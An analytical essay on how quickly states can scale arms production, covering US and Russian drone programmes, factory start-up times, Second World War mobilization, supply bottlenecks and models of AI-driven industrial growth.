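In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of affordable drones within two years. In January 2025 senior Pentagon officials said it was on schedule, but many officials working on it outside the Pentagon said it needed more money and more orders (Robertson, 2025, *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future*). The deadline passed in August 2025, and there seems to be no official public count of how many drones were delivered, so people outside the government can't confirm that Replicator met its goal.

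Its successor, the Drone Dominance Program, has been more open. The Pentagon runs a series of competitions called Gauntlets, in which military operators fly companies' drones. It then buys from the winners.

| Stage | Date | Drones | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauntlet 1 | Early 2026 | About 30,000 | Ordered, with some delivered by June |
| Gauntlet 2 | Late summer 2026 | About 60,000 | Planned purchase |
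| Gauntlets 2.5, 3 and 4 | October 2026 to about autumn 2027 | About 110,000 still needed | Future competitions |
| Whole programme | By 2027 | More than 200,000 | Goal |

*Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) gives the order figures and the goal of 200,000 drones by the end of 2027. *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II* (Edwards, 2026) reports that by June the Pentagon had accepted its first batch and shipped nearly 2,000 more drones to the armed services. To meet that goal, it has to receive about 11,000 a month from June on. Ukraine averaged more than 330,000 a month in 2025.

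The timetable is tight. The first deliveries came about three months after the Gauntlet 1 results. If the last competition is in autumn 2027 and deliveries take as long, its drones will only start to arrive around the end of that year. So the Pentagon would have to order most of the remaining 110,000 drones after Gauntlet 3 or increase its earlier orders.

The drones have improved quickly. In Gauntlet 1, only 24 percent of them flew 10 kilometres. About half a year later, all 11 models that the operators tested at long distance flew 15 kilometres. In the June qualifiers, 49 companies entered 79 designs, which suggests that the United States has no shortage of firms willing to build small drones.

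Prices are less clear. *Pentagon reveals preferred munitions for one-way attack drones* (Terrill, 2026) puts the programme's budget at $1.1 billion, an average of $5,500 per drone if all of it is spent on 200,000 drones. Officials describe the Gauntlet 2 models as cheaper than the first ones, but Harper gives no price for either. By OSW's figures, the Ukrainian government signed contracts in 2024 for 1.6 million drones of various types at about $1,700 each on average. American makers pay higher wages and are moving away from Chinese parts, so some of the price gap will probably remain.

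Those contracts also help explain why the United States is so far behind. Ukraine, which needed drones for its war, committed about $2.7 billion to them in 2024 alone, more than twice the whole budget of Drone Dominance. The American results so far come from a modest peacetime programme, so they probably understate how fast a rich state could build drones in an emergency.

### LUCAS and the Central Command deliveries

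The American long-range drone is LUCAS, the Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System. SpektreWorks, an Arizona company, developed it from the FLM 136, a target drone that imitates the Shahed for air-defence practice. On 3 December 2025 the US command for the Middle East announced its first LUCAS squadron. American forces first used the drone in combat on 28 February 2026, the opening day of the Iran war, according to *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (Simkins, 2026).

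LUCAS was used in combat only twelve weeks after the announcement, but SpektreWorks already had a flying aircraft, and Iran had shown that the idea worked. LUCAS is therefore better evidence of how quickly a state can copy a simple weapon than of how quickly it can invent one.

In November the Pentagon announced that it had delivered over 25,000 "autonomous and counter-drone systems" to the Middle East command during 2026, for about $782 million. Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) reports that more than 24,000 were counter-drone systems, over 100 were uncrewed boats and submarines, and only about 1,300 were one-way attack drones. Russia makes that many attack drones in seven to ten days. At the LUCAS price of about $35,000 each, the 1,300 drones would have cost about $46 million, or 6 percent of the total.

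The large number of counter-drone systems is still some evidence of American speed. After Iranian drones began attacking American positions, the Army bought 13,000 Merops interceptor drones in eight days at about $15,000 each (Livingstone (2026), in *NATO nations size up an interceptor-drone bazaar where low price is everything*). Ukraine had been using Merops since June 2024, so the Army could buy a working design that was already in production.

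In October Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth requested $50 billion to expand autonomous and robotic systems, about 45 times the budget of Drone Dominance, according to *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026). He wants Congress to provide the money through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

The Pentagon would find it hard to spend such a sum quickly on drones like LUCAS. Suppose American output started at 130 a month, roughly the rate of the 2026 deliveries, and doubled every seven and a half months, as Russia's did. After two years, output would reach about 1,200 a month, and the total produced would be about 11,500 drones, costing $400 million. To spend even a tenth of the $50 billion in that time, the Pentagon would have to open many production lines at once, and those lines would compete for the same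 engines and warheads. The United States may well increase output faster than Russia did, since it has more money and no sanctions to evade, but it would have to do so much faster to spend that much.

### Warheads and crews

Devan Plantamura, who founded the warhead start-up Bravo Ordnance, calls an attack drone without a warhead "just a flying object." A drone company can buy cameras from a shop, but it can't buy warheads that way. Explosives must be made in licensed factories and stored safely, and each warhead needs a device that stops it from going off before launch.

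The Pentagon dealt with warheads late. It had the results of Gauntlet 1 in March 2026 but did not name its preferred warheads until May. It chose five suppliers from 17 applicants. Northrop Grumman is an established munitions maker, but most of the others are young firms, and Bravo Ordnance only started in 2025. Using five designs that fit many drones is sensible, though Terrill doesn't report how many warheads the five companies can make.

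The number of crews also limits how many drones a state can use. If Ukraine built and used all eight million FPV drones it can produce in a year, its pilots would have to launch about 22,000 a day. At ten launches per crew per day, this would take 2,200 crews on duty every day, plus others resting or in training. Drones can still reduce the total number of soldiers needed. Ukrainian military sources told OSW that about a dozen operators with enough drones can hold several kilometres of front that once needed dozens of men in trenches.

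### How quickly a design becomes obsolete

A larger fleet adds little military strength if the enemy learns to stop it. OSW cites an estimate that jamming stopped up to 75 percent of all drones on both sides in 2024. Machine vision and fibre-optic cables have since helped small drones resist jamming, but the contest between drones and countermeasures continues with larger ones.

The Geran navigates by satellite signals, which Ukraine jams. Russia counters the jamming with an antenna whose multiple elements can cancel interference from different directions. According to CSIS, a four-element antenna can resist three jammers, and an eight-element one can resist seven. Ukraine's interception rate rose from 77 percent in February 2024 to 97 percent in May, possibly because of a flaw in a new Russian antenna. Better eight-element versions were flying by January 2025, and a 16-element version followed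 in March.

In those three months of 2024, the share of Russian drones that got through fell from 23 percent to 3 percent, so Russia would have needed almost eight times as many to get the same number past the defences. With output doubling every seven months, its factories would have taken about 20 months to make up for the loss by numbers alone, whereas a better antenna solved the problem much faster.

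In 2025, by contrast, the hit rate rose. Anokhin's figures show 90 hits from 2,629 launches in January and 886 hits from 5,131 launches in December. Russia launched about twice as many drones and hit about ten times as many targets, so the increase came more from the higher hit rate than from the extra launches. Better antennas and live video explain part of the improvement. Russia also attacked more targets close to the front, and constant raids were wearing down Ukraine's air defences.

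Interceptor drones then began to threaten the Geran-2. By early 2026 Ukrainian firms were making up to 1,000 interceptors a day, according to Just Security, and in February interceptors were responsible for 70 percent of the Shahed-type drones shot down around Kyiv. One Ukrainian foundation pays less than $2,000 for each interceptor, while a Shahed costs about $35,000, so defenders can now spend less than the attacker.

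Russia responded with jet-powered drones that are meant to be too fast for the cheap interceptors (Aris, 2026, *Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month to outrun Ukraine's interceptors*). The first Russian-made jet model, the Geran-3, had the old airframe, which was too weak for sharp turns at high speed, so Russia designed two new airframes and rebuilt its production lines around them. It had stopped making the Geran-3 by August 2026, about a year and a half after Ukraine first reported Russia's plans to produce it.

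This makes large peacetime stockpiles of drones a poor investment. Suppose a state builds 10,000 drones a month, and each drone loses half its value every six months because the enemy improves its defences. After two years the state owns 240,000 drones, but they are worth only about 86,000 new ones. However long production continues at this rate, the stock will never be worth more than about 92,000 new drones, or roughly nine months' output. The assumed loss is harsh, because an enemy learns more slowly in peacetime and the state can replace antennas and software on stored drones. Still, drones age much faster than artillery shells, so a state should be careful about counting old ones at full value.

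An AI lead could help most with this race. After Ukraine's interception rate peaked in May 2024, Russia took about eight months to fit the Geran with a better antenna. A capable AI could study recordings from failed flights, propose new antenna layouts and test thousands of them in simulation, perhaps within days. Engineers would still have to build the antenna and test it against real jammers, so the upgrade might take two months instead of eight. In 2024, getting the antenna six months sooner would have helped Russia far more than the extra drones it could build in that time.

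CSIS doubts that the United States is set up to use such speed. American programmes usually rely on one main contractor per weapon, treat commercial parts as a risk and require formal approval for changes to weapons already in service. If approval takes a year, using AI to design a new antenna in a day saves very little time. The Gauntlets are an improvement because they let several companies compete with new designs every six months.

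### Can drones replace missiles, aircraft and ships?

Cheap drones have already replaced more expensive weapons for some jobs. OSW attributes 70 to 80 percent of Russian casualties to drones, while Ukraine's security council attributes 60 percent of Russian losses to FPV drones alone. Drones made up for a shortage of artillery shells and forced both armies to pull their tanks and guns back several kilometres. Interceptor drones have also replaced some expensive missiles. The United States used hundreds of Patriot missiles, at more than $3 million each, against Iranian drones before it turned to Merops interceptor drones. It could buy 200 Merops interceptors for the price of one Patriot, and each Patriot it saves remains available against ballistic missiles, which Merops is not designed to stop.

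Range is the main problem with small drones. The Gauntlet's "deep strike" category tested them at 15 kilometres. That range is very useful in a war along a land border, but the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point. In a war over Taiwan, FPV drones would mostly matter to forces already on the island or close to its beaches.

Long-range drones can cross the strait but carry small warheads. The target drone behind LUCAS carries up to 18 kilograms, and most Gerans carry about 50, although some newer ones carry 90 or more. A Tomahawk carries about 450 kilograms, as much as 25 of the target drones. Blast radius grows roughly with the cube root of explosive weight, so the Tomahawk's blast radius is about three times that of one target drone. The 25 small warheads would be better against parked aircraft or fuel tanks spread over a large base, because together they cover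 about three times the area. But all 25 might fail to destroy a bunker or a large bridge that one Tomahawk could destroy.

Russia has more experience with long-range drones than any other country, but it has not replaced its missiles with them. NV's figures imply that it makes over 200 ballistic and cruise missiles a month. In RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's missile plan is on track*, Ukraine's deputy intelligence chief Vadym Skibitskyi reports that Russia launched 61 ballistic missiles in April 2026 and 198 ballistic and hypersonic missiles in July, while its drone output also grew. Russia launches drones and missiles together because the drones use up Ukraine's air defences before the missiles arrive. Anokhin considers this effect more important than the damage the drones do themselves.

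This is strong evidence that the two kinds of weapon work better together, at least against an enemy with good air defences. It is weaker evidence about the best mix for a state starting from nothing, because Russia already had missile factories and little reason to close them. Drones also improved greatly between 2024 and 2026. If later models fly faster, carry heavier warheads and find weak points on their own, they will do more of what missiles do now. But they will probably cost more and take longer to build, as Russia's move from piston engines to jets suggests.

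Aircraft and ships are harder to replace with drones, since much of their value comes from what they carry. A transport aircraft moves troops, and a destroyer carries the large interceptors that protect a fleet from ballistic missiles. Drones may make both more vulnerable close to an enemy's coast, which is a good reason to buy fewer of them or keep them further away. But small drones need something to bring them within range. American forces have launched LUCAS from the flight deck of the USS Santa Barbara. A state with a million short-range drones and no ships or aircraft to carry them could defend its own borders very well, but it couldn't do much for an ally across an ocean.

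## Building new factories and supplying them

Factories for missiles, ships and aircraft are much harder to set up than drone workshops, and even a drone workshop stops when it runs out of motors. Once a state is running its existing plants on extra shifts, it can raise output further only by building new ones, and its suppliers have to expand at the same time. For most weapons this takes roughly four to seven years, and constructing the building is usually a small part of that time.

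### From an empty site to full output

Tesla's car plant in Shanghai is the standard example of a factory built quickly. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts its construction time at 168 days, compared with one to two years for most factories. But the 168 days cover only the middle of the project. Tesla signed its agreement with the city in July 2018, broke ground in January 2019 and handed over the first cars at the end of December 2019, almost 18 months after the agreement. Tesla also already made the same car in California, and the local government badly wanted the plant. An arms maker with a new product and reluctant neighbours should expect to take longer.

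| Step | Case | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Site and permits | Tesla in Shanghai | 6 months from agreement to groundbreaking |
| Construction | Tesla in Shanghai | 168 days |
| Construction | Most factories | One to two years |
| Machine tools and other equipment | Standard to specialised machines | Weeks to more than a year |
| Power connection | American power plants that opened in 2023 | About five years from the first request |
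| Staff | TSMC's chip plant in Arizona | Expected delay of about a year |
| First accepted output | Shell plant in Mesquite, Texas | None 26 months after opening |
| Full rate | American munitions plants in the Second World War | About 15 months after most were built |

The five-year wait for power is a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figure for connecting new power stations to the grid. A small factory can often use spare capacity in the local network, but one that needs a new power station has to wait for that station to be connected.

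TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. In July 2023 it moved the date to 2025 because too few local workers knew how to install its equipment. It brought in technicians from Taiwan and started volume production in the last quarter of 2024, four and a half years after the announcement, even though it had built many such plants before.

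A finished factory can also go years without producing anything useful. The Mesquite shell plant opened in May 2024 and still hadn't made a usable shell 26 months later. Tesla knew when it broke ground that its machines could make its car, but nobody had checked whether Mesquite's machines could make shells.

These times can overlap, because a company can order machines and train workers during construction. The project takes as long as its longest chain of steps that must be done in order. If the building takes 12 months and a forging press takes 18, finishing the building in 6 months doesn't shorten the project.

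A reasonable guess is that a new arms plant takes three to a little over five years to reach its full production rate: 6 to 12 months for the site and permits, 12 to 24 for construction and equipment together, 6 to 12 until the customer accepts the first weapon, and 12 to 15 more to reach full rate. An important supplier that waits for a firm order before starting its own plant can add another year or two. L3Harris hopes to open its two new rocket-motor plants much sooner than that, but it already makes those motors, and its target is for opening the plants, not for reaching full rate.

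### New ships and aircraft

All of this assumes that the state already has a design. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), which covers 104 of the Pentagon's costliest weapon programmes, finds that the major ones now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. That average mixes ships and aircraft with missiles and satellites. The F-35 fighter took nearly 14 years from its development contract in 2001 to its first combat-ready squadron in 2015. The aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took almost nine years from construction contract to delivery, after years of design work.

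GAO expects the average to rise, because several programmes have postponed important milestones without changing their final delivery dates. The Pentagon has a faster route, meant to take no more than five years. But 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology, and some have finished without producing anything that forces could use.

A state that expects a war within five years therefore has to build ships and aircraft that it has already designed, or much simpler ones. Yards can build simple ships very quickly. In July 1942 American yards took 105 days to build a Liberty ship, the standard wartime freighter, and by the end of the war they took 40. But these were slow cargo ships built in huge numbers to a single design, so these times are a poor guide to how fast anyone could build a destroyer.

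### How the United States did it in the 1940s

The American expansion of arms production during the Second World War is the largest on record. The munitions figures in the table below come from Gropman's *Industrial Mobilization*, and the other columns are rounded official counts.

| Year | Combat munitions ($ billion, 1944 prices) | Military aircraft | Tanks | Merchant ships (million deadweight tons) |
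|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 0.3 (average for 1935–39) | 2,000 | Few | 0.3 |
| 1940 | 1.5 | 6,000 | 300 | 0.6 |
| 1941 | 4.5 | 19,000 | 4,100 | 1 |
| 1942 | 20 | 48,000 | 25,000 | 8 |
| 1943 | 38 | 86,000 | 29,500 | 19 |
| 1944 | 42 | 96,000 | 17,600 | 16 |

Munitions output more than quadrupled between 1941 and 1942, a doubling time of under six months. The next year the doubling time lengthened to about 13 months, and in 1944 output hardly grew. Tank production fell that year because the Army had cut its orders.

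The fast growth of 1942 depended on decisions made years earlier. *Arsenal of Democracy*, a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (Hacker 2025), reports that in 1938 foreign governments, mainly Britain and France, ordered five times as many American military aircraft as the United States did. They also paid for new engine factories. The orders took about two years to fill, and only a fraction of the aircraft had arrived when Germany attacked France in May 1940.

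The next month the Army adopted a $6 billion programme to equip 1.2 million soldiers and build factories that could equip four million. By the end of 1940 it had started 22 munitions plants, and by the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 it had finished 57 percent of its planned construction. Shell-filling plants took nine months to build on average, while Britain had never built an ordnance plant in less than a year. The government owned the plants and hired companies such as Quaker Oats and Procter & Gamble to run them, because it cared more about good management than about experience with explosives.

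Pre-war planners expected mobilization to take 18 months. Hacker puts the actual time at about two and a half years, from the June 1940 programme to peak output in the autumn of 1943, but those dates are more than three years apart. Mobilization therefore took about twice as long as planned, even with the head start from the foreign orders.

### Converting the car industry

American carmakers had the best mass-production engineers in the world but little wish to make weapons. Sales were recovering from the Depression, and a tank line would be worthless after the war. According to Wanek's *Arsenal in Transition* (2026), the government first tried persuasion. In April 1941 William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors who ran the production effort, got the companies to agree to cut car output by about 20 percent. The cut would start in August and was measured against a record year,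 so they gave up little. The government later replaced it with a compulsory cut of 43 percent.

After Pearl Harbor, the new War Production Board ordered the companies to stop making cars once they had filled their January quotas. By July 1942, about 95 percent of the industry was doing defence work, a shift that a year and a half of persuasion had not achieved. The Department of War states that American factories made only 139 more cars during the war, though that figure must leave out the January quotas.

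When car factories switched to war production, much of their machinery was unsuitable because it was built to do one operation on one part. New machine tools were scarce, partly because carmakers had kept buying them for civilian models. *Conversion for War*, a wartime engineering paper by Geschelin, describes plants converting with almost no new machine tools. A connecting rod for an Allison aircraft engine took 93 operations, while one for a Cadillac took 25. Even if every old machine could do the new work equally fast, a line with the same number of machines would make only about a quarter as many rods. The shortage was also slow to clear because factories need machine tools to make more of them.

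The carmakers did best with simple products, such as the bombs that aircraft dropped, of which they made nearly 90 percent. For harder products, they often changed the design to suit their machines, which could save a lot of work. Better methods cut the time to make one 20 mm anti-aircraft gun from 132 hours to 35.

Gropman argues that an analyst before the war could have roughly predicted American war production, because in the late 1930s the United States already made 32 percent of the world's manufactured goods, three times as much as Germany and nine times as much as Japan. The economist Raymond Goldsmith, whom Hacker quotes, found in 1946 that each country's peak munitions output was roughly proportional to its prewar industrial workforce multiplied by that workforce's productivity. If this still holds, an AI lead raises wartime output only if it makes industry larger before the war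 or more productive during it.

### What is different now

The United States began its Second World War build-up with a lot of spare capacity. Five million people were still unemployed at the end of 1941, and steel mills had made less than half as much steel in 1939 as ten years earlier. Much of the early growth came from putting idle people and machines back to work. Today, weapons makers have little idle capacity, and the country has lost more than 4.8 million manufacturing jobs since 1990.

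The United States also had time in the Second World War, because Britain and the Soviet Union did most of the fighting against Germany while American factories were being built. Today's American forces are ready to fight at once, so they would use up weapons from the first day of a war, as they did against Iran. Hacker finds that current war plans include no mobilization period.

The factories were out of the enemy's reach as well. Today an enemy could attack factories with malware, saboteurs or long-range missiles. The data company Govini has estimated that 25 well-chosen attacks could cripple much of America's capacity to make advanced weapons. Govini sells software for finding such weaknesses, and its estimate can't be tested in peacetime. But the basic worry is sound, because mergers have left many parts with only one or two makers.

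Access to raw materials and weapon designs has changed too. In the late 1930s the United States and Britain controlled almost 75 percent of the world's mineral production. An official assessment in 2023 found that a national emergency would leave the American armed forces short of 69 materials, and that stockpiles would cover only 38 percent of the shortfall. In 1940 government arsenals owned most weapon designs and could give the drawings to any factory. Companies now own many of the designs, so a government that wants a second manufacturer has to negotiate first.

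The United States has an advantage it lacked in 1940, a permanent arms industry with experienced engineers. The wars in Ukraine and Iran have also brought large orders before any war with China, much as Britain and France placed large orders before Pearl Harbor.

### The smallest-input rule

When each product needs fixed amounts of several inputs, the binding constraint sets output by a simple rule:

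- output = the smallest value, across all inputs, of (amount available ÷ amount needed per unit)

A plant that can assemble 100,000 four-motor drones a month needs 400,000 motors a month to run at full capacity. If it can get only 120,000, it can build only 30,000 drones, and 70 percent of its capacity sits idle.

In 1942, cartridges and shells used so much copper that many of the new munitions plants ran well below capacity. The government virtually shut down gold mining so that miners would move to copper, and the Army released 2,800 soldiers to work in the mines.

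The rule is too strict over longer periods, because engineers can find substitutes. The government soon made pennies from zinc. In the example, the company could switch to a winged drone with a single motor. 120,000 motors would then be more than enough to keep the plant running at full capacity, although the new drones couldn't hover.

Bigger substitutions take much longer. Japan's conquests in Asia cut American rubber imports from 265,000 tons in the last quarter of 1941 to 11,000 in the third quarter of 1942. The United States had 540,000 tons in stock, about 13 months of civilian use. Synthetic rubber existed but hardly anyone made it, and synthetic output didn't reach the prewar level of imports until the end of 1943. The stockpile covered about half of the two-year gap, and rationing and recycling had to cover the rest.

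### The inputs most likely to run short

Recent projects show how long it takes to add capacity for several important inputs.

| Input | Project | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-earth magnets | MP Materials, Texas | 33 months from groundbreaking to trial magnets |
| Explosives | Army TNT plant, Kentucky | About four years from contract to completion (planned) |
| Battery cells | Panasonic, Kansas | 32 months from groundbreaking to mass production |
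| Advanced chips | TSMC, Arizona | Four and a half years from announcement to volume production |

**Magnets.** Electric motors, missile fins and radars use strong magnets that contain rare earths, a group of metals refined mostly in China. In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. The next month Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for a week because it had run out of magnets. The United States has large rare-earth deposits, but its mining companies have struggled to compete with cheaper foreign producers.

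The quantities are small, though. If each drone motor needs 10 grams of magnet, 100,000 four-motor drones a month need 4 tonnes, or 48 tonnes a year. Even at $200 a kilogram, a year's supply would cost less than $10 million. A government worried about drone motors could stockpile magnets in advance. It would have to buy finished magnets rather than ore because, as Harrison points out, a stockpile is only as useful as industry's ability to process it. Missiles and aircraft need more specialised magnets, which are harder to stockpile because each design uses its own shapes and grades.

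**Explosives.** The United States stopped making TNT in 1986. In November 2024 the Army signed a $435 million contract for a new plant in Kentucky, due to open in 2028. By comparison, a US TNT plant first funded in 1940 was working about 18 months later. The Kentucky plant may open later than 2028, because the contractor is the American arm of Repkon, the Turkish company whose machines have caused so much trouble at Mesquite. Civilian industry can't help much, because few commercial plants can make military explosives safely.

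**Batteries** should be a much smaller problem for a country with an electric car industry. A small attack drone carries roughly 0.2 kilowatt-hours of battery, so ten million of them would need 2 million kilowatt-hours, about 6 percent of what the Kansas plant can make in a year at full capacity. The government could get that much by diverting part of one car-battery plant, as it diverted the car industry in 1942. But such plants need refined graphite and other materials, most of which come from China.

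**Chips.** Weapons mostly use older chips, and a small drone can recognise targets with a cheap one. A state can stockpile several years' worth of these. It can't do the same with the advanced chips for its data centres, because it needs huge numbers of them and wants to replace them with better ones every year or two. A shortage of advanced chips would therefore hurt the state's AI lead long before it stopped missile production.

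**Skilled workers.** In the 1940s women who were new to factory work filled many of the extra jobs, and by 1943 they made up about a third of the aircraft workforce. They could learn quickly because mass production had divided the work into simple steps. Rocket-motor and chip plants have fewer jobs like that, and TSMC's trouble in Arizona came from a shortage of experienced installers. Training such workers takes years, so the quickest remedy is usually to borrow them from another country or industry.

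### Data centres and arms plants

A state that wants to keep an AI lead has to build data centres, which, like new factories, need electricity, transformers, cooling equipment and electricians. Nobody seems to have measured how much data centres are slowing down arms plants, but Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres used 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023 and would use 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028. American electricity output has been almost flat since 2000, so even a few percentage points are hard to supply quickly.

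*The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that a server with eight AI chips draws about 12 kilowatts and costs $425,000, including its share of the building. On those figures, a one-gigawatt data centre holds about 83,000 servers and costs $35 billion. Running all year, it uses enough electricity to smelt roughly 600,000 tonnes of aluminium, close to what American smelters produced in 2024.

Competition with data centres for electricity matters most for producing metals and chemicals. Assembling missiles or drones takes little electricity, so data centres will rarely leave a missile plant short of it. The plant is more likely to lose electricians and engineers, because technology companies can pay them more.

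The Second World War suggests that a government can get much more out of its existing power stations. Between 1939 and 1944, US generating capacity grew by only 26 percent, even though aluminium plants and the atomic bomb project needed enormous amounts of electricity. The government combined the separate power companies into large pools and sent electricity where it was needed most urgently. According to Gropman, it never had to cut anyone's supply for lack of power.

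The data centre boom could help in an emergency, because crews have been trained, electrical equipment makers have many orders and companies have learned to put up large buildings quickly. In 1940 the car industry used more steel, rubber and nickel than any other civilian industry, which made it an obstacle to rearmament at first and a great asset later. A government could redirect data centre builders in the same way. But crews moved to arms plants would no longer be adding computing power, so the state would give up some of its future AI lead to get weapons sooner.

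### Which steps AI shortens

In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the Navy engineer Sean Lavelle divides the making of a weapon into stages: observing the battlefield, having an idea, doing the basic science, designing, testing, manufacturing and fielding. Skilled human thinking is now the scarcest input in all of them. Lavelle argues that if AI makes it abundant, laboratories, test ranges and production lines will become the scarce inputs, so a country should build them before the AI arrives. This is the smallest-input rule with intelligence counted as an input.

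Lavelle also recommends buying large numbers of cheap weapons with short service lives, so that flexible factories always have work and can switch quickly to a better design. Drones in Ukraine become outdated quickly, which supports this approach. It is harder to apply to ships, because the shipyard, crew and port all have to suit the design.

AI should help most at the start of building a new plant. It could compare sites, draft permit applications and design the building within days, although officials and neighbours would still need time to object. It could also work out which machines every likely design would need, and order those with long delivery times before the design was final. It couldn't make a supplier finish a press sooner or make concrete set faster. During start-up, it could help with faulty machines and new workers, as in existing plants.

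As a rough guess, very good AI with human construction crews might cut the permit stage to 3–6 months, construction and equipment to 9–15 months, the stage from there to first accepted output to 4–8 months, and the climb to full production rate to 6–9 months. The whole process would then take about two to three years instead of three to five. Robot crews could shorten construction further if they existed in large numbers.

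This guess may be too cautious, because better designs and production methods can also reduce how many factories a state needs. Redesigning the 20 mm gun let the same workers make almost four times as many. Shipyards learned to build a Liberty ship in 40 days instead of 105, so each slipway could deliver about two and a half times as many ships. American engineers needed years of practice to find those improvements. If an AI could find most of them before production began, the state would gain as much as it would from building several new plants. Gains this large are more likely for new weapons than for those that manufacturers have spent decades refining.

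Design programmes might become even shorter. Immature technology, changing requirements and waiting for decisions account for much of the 12-year average, and a capable AI could settle many engineering questions in simulation. Flight tests and sea trials would still be necessary, and people would still be tempted to keep improving the design. Wanek finds that constant design changes slowed production in the Second World War. An AI that keeps proposing improvements could make that problem worse unless someone decides when to stop changing the design.

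Some of the most useful preparation is cheap and doesn't need AI. By 1940 American planners had surveyed 30,000 companies to find out what each could make in a war, and over 90 percent of the Army's wartime ordnance contracts went to firms they had visited. An AI could probably repeat that survey in weeks and keep it up to date. But the planners also placed small "educational orders" so that companies could practise making a weapon before anyone needed it in large numbers. Winchester estimated that making M1 rifles under one of these orders saved a year when the real orders came.

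## How fast an industry run by AI and robots could grow

Every plant described so far needs people to build, run and repair it, and a country has only so many people. If AI and robots could do all of that work, factories could make their own workforce, and industry could grow much faster than it ever has. Nobody has achieved this, so all estimates of the growth rate come from models. In the most detailed model, output could eventually double in a little over a year, but the first doubling would take about four or five years.

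### Why labour sets the pace today

Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that labour has always held back physical production, because a country can manufacture more machines but not more workers. Until there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, a second car plant is worth little if nobody is free to work in it. Binder says this is why Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Most of the rest replaces worn-out capital (the machines and buildings used in production).

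A hypothetical country has 100 machines and 100 workers, one to a machine. Each working machine makes half a new machine a year, after allowing for wear. A year later there are 150 machines, but 50 are idle because there is no one to run them, so output has not grown. If the machines can also make cheap robots to run the new ones, all 150 work, and the country has 225 machines after two years and almost 5,800 after ten.

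Something similar may have happened with land during the Industrial Revolution. *Explosive growth from substitution* describes research that compares land rents with the growth of capital in that period. Population and capital grew quickly after 1750, which should have made land scarcer and more expensive, yet rents stayed almost flat. This was probably because coal replaced fuels grown on land, so industry could expand without using more of it. The parallel makes the argument about labour more plausible, but it doesn't show how fast an automated economy would grow.

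### Input-output tables and the maximum growth rate

Binder estimates the speed from input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. An entry for aluminium smelting, for example, gives the value of the electricity used to make a dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables list the machines and buildings that each industry holds. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Predicting the growth of an economy that makes little except more machinery is much harder.

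An economy's output has to cover the goods and services it uses up, replacements for worn-out capital, and any new capital. If people consume none of it, the growth rate follows:

- growth rate = (output − inputs used up − replacements) ÷ capital

Suppose an industry with $80 million of capital makes $100 million of goods a year, uses up $50 million of inputs and has to replace $8 million of worn-out capital. It has $42 million left to invest, so it can grow at a rate of 0.525 a year and double in about 1.3 years.

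With hundreds of industries, the same sum becomes a matrix equation:

- x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the output of each industry. For each dollar of output, A gives the inputs used up, D the replacements for worn-out capital and K the capital needed. Most mixes of industries waste something, for example by making more steel than the machinery makers can use. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the mix in which nothing is left over and every industry grows at the same rate g, which is the maximum growth rate.

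### Doubling in a little over a year

The first part of Binder's study, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, applies this method to 398 American industries, using the government's tables for 2017. It assumes full automation but no other new technology. The results below are for plants that run round the clock except during maintenance. Each row adds one complication to the row above.

| What the calculation includes | Maximum growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
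|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.0 year |
| Construction and installation delays | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Some output goes to consumers | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

A rate of 0.59 means output grows by about 80 percent a year. Results for other rich countries are similar. With free labour and today's working hours, output doubles in 1.0 to 1.8 years in most of the 18 countries in the study. The study does not include China, the rival that matters most to American planners.

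Having to build robots slows economic growth very little because they pay for themselves quickly. A robot that works around the clock all year at a human pace does $260,000 worth of work at $30 an hour. If it costs $30,000, it earns that back in six weeks. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the doubling time in the second row only rises from 0.9 to 1.5 years.

The cost of computing is less certain. Binder uses an estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain which implies that a $425,000 server with eight AI chips can replace about 130 workers. But plausible estimates span four orders of magnitude. At the upper end, 100 times the central estimate, a server would replace about one worker and take almost five years to pay for itself. Growth would then be much slower until computing became cheaper.

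The energy estimate is also rather generous. Oil would run short by the time the economy had quadrupled. An economy that ran entirely on solar panels and batteries, or on nuclear power, would take about a year and a half to double, not counting construction delays. A state in an arms race would probably burn its coal and gas first and accept the damage to the climate.

### Why the first doubling takes years

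All these rates are for an economy that already has the best mix of industries for growth. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts from the current US economy, which makes too many consumer goods and services and far too little machinery.

| Industry | Share of output now | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
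| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Robots | Almost none | 1.4% |

Machinery's share has to rise sixteenfold, and the economy needs machinery to make more machinery. Scrapping buildings and equipment that the new economy doesn't need would save a few months at most, because much of the surplus is housing, which is of little use for building factories.

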